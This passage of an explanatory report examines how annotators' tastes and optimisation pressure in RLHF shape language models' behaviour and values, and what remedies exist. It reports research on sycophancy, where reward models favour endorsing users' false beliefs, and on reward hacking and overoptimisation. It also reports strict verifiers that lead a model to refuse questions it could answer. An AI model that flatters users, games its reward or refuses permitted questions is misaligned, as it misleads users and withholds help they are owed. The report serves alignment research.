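They also measured the mismatch in practice. After standard training, the KL divergence between Llama-2-7B's responses and the preferences implied by the reward model was 2.23. It fell to 1.57 when they replaced the usual penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over more responses. These figures measure only how well the policy matched the reward model, not how well it matched people.

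*Distortion of AI Alignment* also applies its worst-case ratio, the best possible average benefit divided by the average benefit achieved, to trained policies. When developers set no limit on drift and people choose very consistently, this ratio can be about twice as large for standard RLHF as for the best possible method. With a limit on drift, the ratio for standard RLHF can grow exponentially as choices become more consistent, or even have no upper bound, depending on which pairs of answers people compare. These worst cases may be rare, but they are a reason not to treat the drift penalty as a safeguard for minorities.

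Losing the minority's answer is a problem only if the 40% hold a defensible view, for example about what humility is or how blunt advice should be.

### Experiments on sycophancy

The best evidence for the mechanism concerns many annotators' apparent preference for answers that endorse a user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues added signs of the user's belief to factual questions. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and guesses that it can. In others, the user challenges a correct answer by asking whether the model is sure.

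Publicly available reward models scored 128 generated responses to each prompt, 64 that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the endorsing responses had the higher average score. The rate was similar for three reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

They then used best-of-N sampling with a different language model to test whether this score gap predicted the effect of optimization. As N grew, the same reward model made sycophancy more common on prompts where endorsing responses scored higher on average, and less common on prompts where corrections did.

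The language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the researchers used an existing model whose training reward may have differed from the scores they measured. The score gaps could partly reflect style. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two sets of responses, and a reward model may score an encouraging tone higher whether or not the answer endorses a mistake.

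The average gap is also a reliable guide only under weak optimization. Suppose every endorsing response scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and 10% score 3. Endorsing responses have the higher average, 1 against 0.3. If the starting policy produces both kinds equally often, endorsement rises to 55% at β = 0.5. Under stronger optimization, at β = 2, it falls to 15% because the few corrections that score 3 now get most of the probability. If the scores for endorsements and corrections were swapped, a policy could look safe in a short trial and become sycophantic later.

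Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. Developers subtract an amount λ from the score of each response that endorses a false belief, with

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among endorsing responses and m₀ the average among the rest. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, no correction is necessary. Of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting one, the result is the closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would have produced. In the apology example, λ is exactly the score gap of 0.323, and apologies stay at 50%.

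Nobody has yet trained a policy with this exact correction, although the paper cites earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Developers would need a program that reliably detects endorsement, and the policy might learn to exploit the program's mistakes. A more basic problem is that developers can only penalise annotators' tastes they have noticed. The correction also holds the feature at the starting policy's level, which may be wrong if part of the preference is legitimate.

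### Why extra pressure can favour the quirk

Reward models learn about real quality as well as annotators' quirks, so moderate optimization can improve a policy even when the labels are flawed. To see how this changes with stronger optimization, suppose half of the starting responses are helpful, and helpfulness is unrelated to whether a response contains an apology. Suppose helpfulness raises the score by 2, and the five annotators' labels again add 0.323 for an apology. Readers gain 1 unit from a helpful response and lose 0.3 from an unnecessary apology.

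| Optimization pressure (β) | Helpful responses | Responses with an apology | Average value to readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.35 |
| 1 | 88% | 58% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 98% | 66% | 0.79 |
| 10 | 100% | 96% | 0.71 |

Between β = 2 and β = 10, helpfulness can barely improve further but apologies can still increase, so the reward keeps rising while readers become worse off.

Researchers call this reward overoptimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which Gao and colleagues found that true quality first rises roughly with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, then falls. The paper argues that the turning point must depend on how many comparisons were used to train the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same problem in best-of-N selection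 and in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on people's choices without a separate reward model.

True reward can fall steeply. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a small example with invented numbers, in which the flawed reward favours outputs that are bad but initially rare. With a drift penalty, true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then drops to 0.40 under strong optimization. With best-of-N, it reaches 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as the method settles on one of the bad outputs. The example shows that such falls are possible but doesn't indicate how common they are.

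### Changing whose opinions go into training

No published study appears to have directly tested whether reinforcement learning amplifies the tastes of particular value annotators. A direct test would require training several policies on value labels from different small pools of annotators, then checking whether each policy exaggerated its own pool's tastes. The nearest experiments vary which large social group's opinions are used.

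*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. The researchers built training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Every model began with supervised fine-tuning, where it learned to imitate example answers. Some then went through DPO, GRPO or both. The researchers varied the mix of answers in the last stage and kept the earlier stages balanced.

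They counted how often a model's answer matched each group's. If Democrats gave 70% of the training answers and 85% of the model's matches were with Democrats, amplification was +15 points. The table shows their results averaged over the three models, three pairs of groups and eight unequal mixtures.

| Training | Amplification on trained questions | Range | Amplification on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
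| Fine-tuning only | +15.4 | +13.2 to +17.3 | −5.0 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO | +16.5 | +13.6 to +18.0 | −6.6 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO | +8.9 | +1.1 to +15.2 | −7.7 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | +0.2 to +8.4 | −10.3 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −5.7 to +17.6 | −8.8 |

A model that always gave the more common answer would score +25, so the figures for fine-tuning and DPO are large. But much of their size may come from the measurement, because Liu and colleagues recorded only the model's most probable answer. A model that copied a 60–40 mixture perfectly would therefore count as giving the 60% answer every time.

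They repeated the analysis with full probabilities and still found amplification, though less of it. That measure can also exaggerate amplification. If 55% of one group and 45% of the other choose an answer, a model that gives it 60% of the time already counts as completely aligned with the first group. Sampling many answers from each model and comparing the answers' shares with the training mixture would be a fairer test.

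The training paths that ended with GRPO amplified annotators' tastes least, so reinforcement learning isn't the main cause of the amplification in these results. The runs had no drift penalty, and under the theory the majority answer should then take over completely if training continues long enough, but these runs were short. GRPO also learns little from a prompt once all eight sampled responses choose the same option, because they then earn almost the same reward.

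The models showed little amplification on questions the training didn't cover, and they stayed close to the mixture when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Their opinions still shifted towards the more common group in both cases, though on new questions they shifted less than the mixture would suggest. So a skewed pool of annotators can influence a policy without the policy exaggerating the skew.

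Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Using DPO and seven starting models, they trained separate models on the ratings of different groups. Models trained on women's ratings gave less toxic responses than models trained on men's, and an AI judge scored models trained on liberals' ratings as more emotionally aware than models trained on conservatives'. The differences were about 3 to 5 percentage points.

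These differences don't simply match the ratings. Conservatives had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than liberals had, yet the model trained on their ratings scored lower. One possible reason is that stricter raters mark more responses as needing improvement. The study can't isolate individual tastes, because people within each group often disagreed about toxicity (alphas of 0.33 to 0.44). When Ali and colleagues trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 but GRPO lowered it by only 0.020, so their reinforcement learning barely changed the policy.

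Changing the annotator pool can matter more when it reverses a label. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators rated harm an average of 13 points higher on a 0 to 100 scale. For those prompts, training on the majority labels could push a policy in opposite directions depending on which annotators are kept.

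### What happens to values and variety in ordinary training

Some exaggeration happens before reinforcement learning begins. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that superficial features of answers had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's preferences but +0.36 with reward models' preferences. The cause seems to be patterns in the training data. A policy optimized against such a reward model would add more of these features, even though people slightly dislike them.

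Yet ordinary preference training doesn't always shift a model's values. *Value Drifts* (2025) trained models on two popular preference data sets with three methods, including PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The models' expressed stances on topics such as abortion barely changed after supervised fine-tuning. The covariance theorem may explain why. If the rewards are unrelated to an answer's stance on abortion, optimizing them doesn't systematically push the policy toward a different stance. The result is reassuring about those data sets, but we can't infer much from it about a verifier that developers have trained specifically to reward values.

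*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) followed Olmo-3-7B through its stages of training and asked it for opinions in several ways. Most of the biases that persisted when the question was reworded were already present before fine-tuning. Biases that disappeared with rewording kept growing through fine-tuning, DPO and the final stage of reinforcement learning. That final stage used rewards that a program could check, so annotators' tastes can't explain the growth there.

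Training on preferences also seems to reduce variety. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), an earlier study found that supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity but DPO reduced it. After this training, models gave essentially the same answer every time to between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. This consistency is desirable when only one answer is true, so it would be more worrying for questions about values.

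### When tastes average out

The enthusiast's influence depends on everyone else being indifferent. If another annotator dislikes apologies just as strongly and picks responses containing them 10% of the time, the pooled preference returns to 50% and optimization has nothing to amplify. Large pools make such cancellation more likely, and weak optimization limits the effect of any remaining preference.

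Ten times the pressure (β) requires about a hundred times as many annotators. Suppose annotators' preferences for apologies are centred on 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average of 100 randomly chosen annotators will typically be off by 20/√100 = 2 points. At β = 1, a pooled preference of 52% makes the policy apologise 52% of the time, which hardly matters. At β = 10, the policy apologises 69% of the time. Bringing that back down to 52% means cutting the typical error to 0.2 points, which takes 10,000 annotators because the error shrinks only with the square root of the pool size.

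That calculation covers one feature, but a policy can vary in thousands. Even if the pool of annotators is representative on most of them, it will lean unusually far on a few by chance. A deviation of three times the typical size gives a pooled preference of 56%, which grows to 92% at β = 10. Developers can't know in advance which features these will be, so they would have to look for them after training.

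A larger pool of annotators doesn't help if they share a leaning that the public doesn't. In the earlier example of the annotator strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe, the overall preference for comforting responses rose by 3 percentage points. If people would otherwise be evenly split, that rise would bring the preference to 53%, and optimization at β = 10 would turn it into 77%.

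## Which changes to labels, verifiers or training help?

Adding annotators can average out random mistakes, but it can't fix unclear instructions. Developers therefore need some idea of why annotators disagree before they choose a remedy.

| Problem | What can help | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | More labels, or more labels per text | Money, or fewer texts |
| Unclear instructions | A more precise guide | The guide's writers decide the disputed cases |
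| Stable differences between readers | Predicting the spread of answers, or each annotator's answers | Records of who labelled what, and a rule for combining views |
| Too much optimization pressure | Stopping earlier, discounting uncertain scores, withholding reward | Less learning, and sometimes more refusals |

### Spending a labelling budget

A developer who can afford 10,000 labels could buy one label for each of 10,000 texts or 100 labels for each of 100 texts. The better choice depends on what the labels are for.

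Suppose 60% of readers see humility in each of a set of texts. Verifier A predicts 60% and verifier B predicts 75%. If one reader labels each text 0 or 1, the average absolute error is 0.48 for A and 0.45 for B, so B looks better even though A is correct. If the label is instead the share of 100 readers who see humility, A's average error drops to about 0.04 and B's to about 0.15.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) examines how many ratings it takes to distinguish a model whose answers follow the same distribution as people's from a slightly worse one. It uses simulated ratings based on real data sets of toxic and offensive posts. For many measures, five to ten ratings per text were too few. With a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per text could work better than collecting fewer ratings on more texts.

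But extra texts helped more than extra ratings per text when Homan and colleagues only counted the texts on which each model came closer to people's average, because a small change in the average seldom changes which model is closer. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also found that rating each document once ranked systems more consistently than rating half as many documents twice. It only compared one rating per document with two, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from dozens.

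These simulations treated every rating as independent, although a strict annotator is usually strict on many texts. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tracked annotators across texts. In one data set, the same people labelled all 20 comments in a batch. Accounting for this raised the number of ratings needed to compare two models' accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

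These results all concern testing. For training data, Homan and colleagues cite a 2014 study that favoured labelling more texts once each. That makes sense if labelling mistakes are random, because a reward model can average them out across similar texts.

The number of people matters separately from the number of labels. If tastes vary as much as in the earlier apology example, a pool of five people will typically be off by about 9 points, however many texts they label. A larger pool costs more to recruit and train, and each person gets less practice.

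### Rewriting the instructions

For Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad's *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), three annotators judged whether AI answers to questions about images were correct. In early trials, all three agreed 61% of the time. Some annotators had objected to ambiguous details, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers revised the annotation guide to focus on major errors and omissions, and unanimous agreement rose to 75%.

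Agreement between pairs of annotators rose from 74% to about 83%, and PABAK rose from 0.48 to 0.67. Practice may explain part of the gain. The annotators were also expensive, at $250 an hour.

Like the narrow definition of benevolence described earlier, the new guide removed some of the disagreement by imposing a rule. An annotator who cares about the liquid may still think the answer is wrong, but now has instructions to ignore the liquid.

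If developers publish a written rule, other people can find the sentence they object to and argue for a different one. They can't do that with the habits the rule replaces, which annotators never put into words. This is a good argument for publishing rules, but it doesn't justify any particular rule, and it is much weaker if developers ignore objections.

Developers can measure how much a labeling guide changes the labels by having a second group label the same texts without it. If people who use the guide agree with each other but often differ from the second group, the guide has replaced the ordinary reading with a narrower one.

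### Predicting the spread of answers

When readers consistently disagree, a reward model can predict both the average and the spread of their scores. Zhang and colleagues, who studied divided preferences in *MultiPref* and *HelpSteer2*, gave each answer a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ. Their model predicts a tie if two answers' scores differ by less than 0.5, a slight preference if they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and a strong preference if they differ by more.

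Suppose answer A has a mean score of 3 and answer B a mean score of 2.5. If their scores vary independently, the predicted judgements depend heavily on σ.

| Judgement | σ = 0.2 for both answers | σ = 1 for both answers |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | 0% | 24% |
| A slightly better | 50% | 26% |
| Tie | 50% | 26% |
| B slightly better | 0% | 16% |
| B much better | 0% | 8% |

A reward model that predicts only the mean would give the same score gap in both cases. Training adjusts μ and σ until the predicted shares fit the annotators' judgements.

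On *MultiPref*, this model picked the answer people preferred about as often as a Bradley-Terry model did (66.4% against 66.3%), but it was better at finding pairs that divided annotators, with an AUC of 0.615 against 0.458. On *HelpSteer2*, the AUC rose from 0.482 to 0.582, and a version that predicted the share of annotators giving each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.648. Even that version ranks a pair annotators agreed on as more divisive than one they disagreed on about a third of the time.

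The predictions can still help developers decide which cases to check by hand. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts with the highest predicted disagreement in *WildBench*, a benchmark of real user requests. In 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and the benchmark's AI judge favoured complying every time. The researchers suggest removing cases that divide people or treating them differently in training, but did not train a policy to test this.

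Simple choices between answers can't determine both the means (μ) and the standard deviations (σ), because doubling all of them leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Zhang and colleagues address this by using the strength of each preference, while *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds rough quality labels.

A mean and a standard deviation also describe a polarised audience badly. If half of readers score an answer 1 and half score it 5, a bell curve peaks at 3, which nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows the predicted distribution of scores to have several peaks, and this happens more often for answers that divide people more strongly.

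### Modelling individuals and choosing a jury

Another approach predicts each annotator's judgments. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) does this by learning a few shared scoring functions and a set of weights for each annotator, rather than training a separate reward model for each person. Suppose an answer scores 5 for warmth and 1 for directness. Its predicted score is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 for someone who weights warmth at 0.8 and directness at 0.2, but 2.2 for someone whose weights are 0.3 and 0.7.

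The annotators' models then become candidates for a jury, which is selected democratically and adapted in later stages. Developers can see whose predicted views count, which a single pooled score doesn't show.

Personalisation requires more detailed data. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) points out that many personalised methods need training data that records who gave each label. Public data sets often leave this out. Models of individuals are also less accurate for people who weren't in the training data. A short questionnaire can help, like the 25 questions that improved predictions of how people would rate posts, but every new person has to answer it.

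### Calibrating predictions to values

A verifier is calibrated if, among the texts it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% of labels are positive. It can be calibrated overall and still be wrong about every group of readers. If 90% of one group and 10% of an equally large group call a text unsafe, a prediction of 50% is correct for the two groups combined but off by 40 percentage points for each.

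Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, try to make predictions reliable for each group of labels. They can group labels by the value behind them, so one person's labels may fall into different groups if that person judged one text out of care and another out of respect for authority. They infer these groups from annotators' written reasons or assign them from a list of values such as Schwartz's. When neither method suits the task, they group labels by annotators' backgrounds. The model learns an adjustment for each group, and for ordinary labels, training penalises any gap between the group's average prediction and its actual labels.

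On data sorted by Schwartz's ten values, the method had an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.72 for a model trained only on majority labels. On Anthropic's preference data, it identified the preferred answer 64% of the time, compared with 61%.

The larger gain is less impressive because GPT-4 supplied the labels for the Schwartz-sorted data, which come from the *Value Kaleidoscope* project. The new method also received the value behind each test label, while the majority model did not. A simpler method given the same information reached 0.87. A developer scoring a new answer has no annotator's value to supply and would have to choose whose prediction to use.

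### The choice that remains

A policy that gives everyone the same answer needs a rule for combining different views, even if the reward models are perfect. Suppose 70% of users belong to one group and 30% to another, and we know exactly how much each group benefits from each of three answers.

| Answer | Benefit to the 70% | Benefit to the 30% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 4.2 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 6.2 |
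| C | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Majority rule selects A, the highest average selects B, and the rule that helps the worse-off group most selects C. Better labels can't show which rule is right, because the rules give different weight to small groups and strong preferences, and how much weight these should get is a moral or political choice.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes conditions under which the best single policy maximises average reward across types of people. Following this utilitarian rule may require knowing each annotator's type. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that a method can account for diverse preferences and still reduce several acceptable answers to one target. Developers can avoid part of the problem by giving different users different answers, but they then have to decide which values users may change.

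### Stopping earlier

Developers can also keep the same verifier and optimise less against it, because further training can lower scores on a stronger evaluation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models against written criteria, then tested them on different questions with such an evaluation. On medical questions, the stronger evaluation's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined, averaging 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while the score used for training rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger evaluation's score fell 22 points from its peak.

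To find the peak, developers need a better evaluation than the reward. *EvalStop* (2026) simulates a rule that stops training after several consecutive declines on outside evaluations. The rule cut short 1.5% of healthy runs, compared with about 65% for stopping at a fixed amount of progress. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), researchers instead stopped training Llama2-7B when a detector found signs of reward hacking. GPT-4 judged the results better than those from training with a standard drift penalty.

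An outside evaluation won't help if its judges share the annotators' taste, because its scores will keep rising too. Stopping early limits a quirk but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example, readers were best off at β = 2, where 66% of responses already contained an apology.

### Discounting uncertain scores

A reward model's highest scores may be its least reliable, so developers can lower a score when it is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) calls this pessimism. If one answer scores 5 with a standard deviation of 2 and another scores 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, subtracting one standard deviation from each score gives 3 and 3.5, so the second answer now ranks higher.

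Yan and colleagues warn that training only on the lowest reward from a set of plausible reward models tends to produce overly cautious policies with mediocre results. They instead combined that lowest reward with an ordinary one.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, instead reduce the influence of uncertain scores. Their reward model predicts a range for each score, and a wider range means more noise. They multiply the answer's advantage by

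signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

If the noise variance is nine times the signal variance, the weight is 0.1. In one example, a user asks for a brief tip. A rambling answer gets 20 points, a good one gets 8, and the group average is 9. The weight greatly reduces how much training encourages rambling. But the average still includes the 20, so the good answer is below average and training still discourages it slightly.

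The method uses 20% of the training data to calibrate the ranges. On the half of *HelpSteer* answers with the least uncertainty, its predictions explained 54% of the variation in scores, compared with 36% for an ordinary model on randomly chosen answers. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of trained policies to future work.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) also discounts rewards when annotators' judgments vary, and reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking. The tests used simple decision tasks and simulated physical control, so they are weak evidence about language models.

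Uncertainty estimates can also miss important errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes earlier work by Gleave and Irving, in which disagreement among reward models was only weakly related to their errors, partly because the models all shared the same base model. A taste shared by every annotator would likewise produce confident scores, so developers would have to correct it separately, as with sycophancy.

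If the penalty reflects disagreement between people, it also favours answers that nobody minds over answers that some people love and others dislike. This may work well for advice about grief but poorly for satire.

### Withholding reward when judges disagree

A simpler option is to learn nothing from disputed answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using two AI judges to rate its answers. When the two ratings of an answer differed by more than 30% of the scale, the researchers replaced its reward with the average reward of the undisputed answers to the same prompt, which gave the disputed answer an advantage of zero.

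| Training reward | Score on HealthBench, a medical test |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.257 |
| Average of two judges | 0.307 |
| Best single judge of five | 0.339 |
| Average of two judges, disputed answers dropped | 0.347 |

Dropping about 5% of the answers made a large difference to the two-judge average, but the result was less than a point above the best single judge. Liu and colleagues tried several thresholds and reported the best, so some of that lead may be luck. The method also needs two judges for every answer. It relies on disagreements between AI systems, which often make the same mistakes, so it would miss many cases that divide people.

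Withholding reward is not neutral either, because it does nothing to correct the original model's lean on disputed questions.

Developers can also make the verifier stricter, so that it rewards an answer only when its confidence is high. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) measures the drawbacks of this on factual questions. In the first and last rows below, the model received 0.85 points for saying that it didn't know.

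| Reward for a Qwen model | Refuses | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge, default threshold | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| AI judge, strict threshold | 63% | 4% | 33% |
| Known correct answers | 38% | 16% | 46% |

With the strict judge, 89% of the answers the model gave were right, compared with 60% at the default threshold. But the model gave a third fewer right answers overall, and it refused 82% of the questions about capitals of former states whose answers it knew. The run with known answers had a better tradeoff, but questions about values often have no answer key. A strict value verifier could similarly teach a policy to avoid moral subjects, since a refusal may be less likely than an answer to break a rule.

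### What to report with a value verifier

Readers can judge which of these remedies a verifier needs only if its developers publish how they collected the labels. Pandita and colleagues note that public benchmarks often omit persistent annotator identifiers, which let others check whether a few people shaped the results. Random codes can serve as identifiers without revealing names. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that some answers reflect a stable preference and others no preference at all. Repeat labels are therefore also important, because developers should find out which kind of answers they have before combining them.

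| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Measure | The agreement measure and the full table of counts, so that readers can calculate others |
| Prevalence | How often annotators used each label, and how the developers selected the texts |
| Annotators per item | The number of independent labels per text, before any discussion or filtering |
| Pool size | The number of annotators, how the developers recruited them, and the largest share of labels from one person |
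| Repeat consistency | How often annotators gave the same label again after a delay |
| Unseen annotators | How well the verifier matches people whose labels it never trained on, and how well those people match each other |
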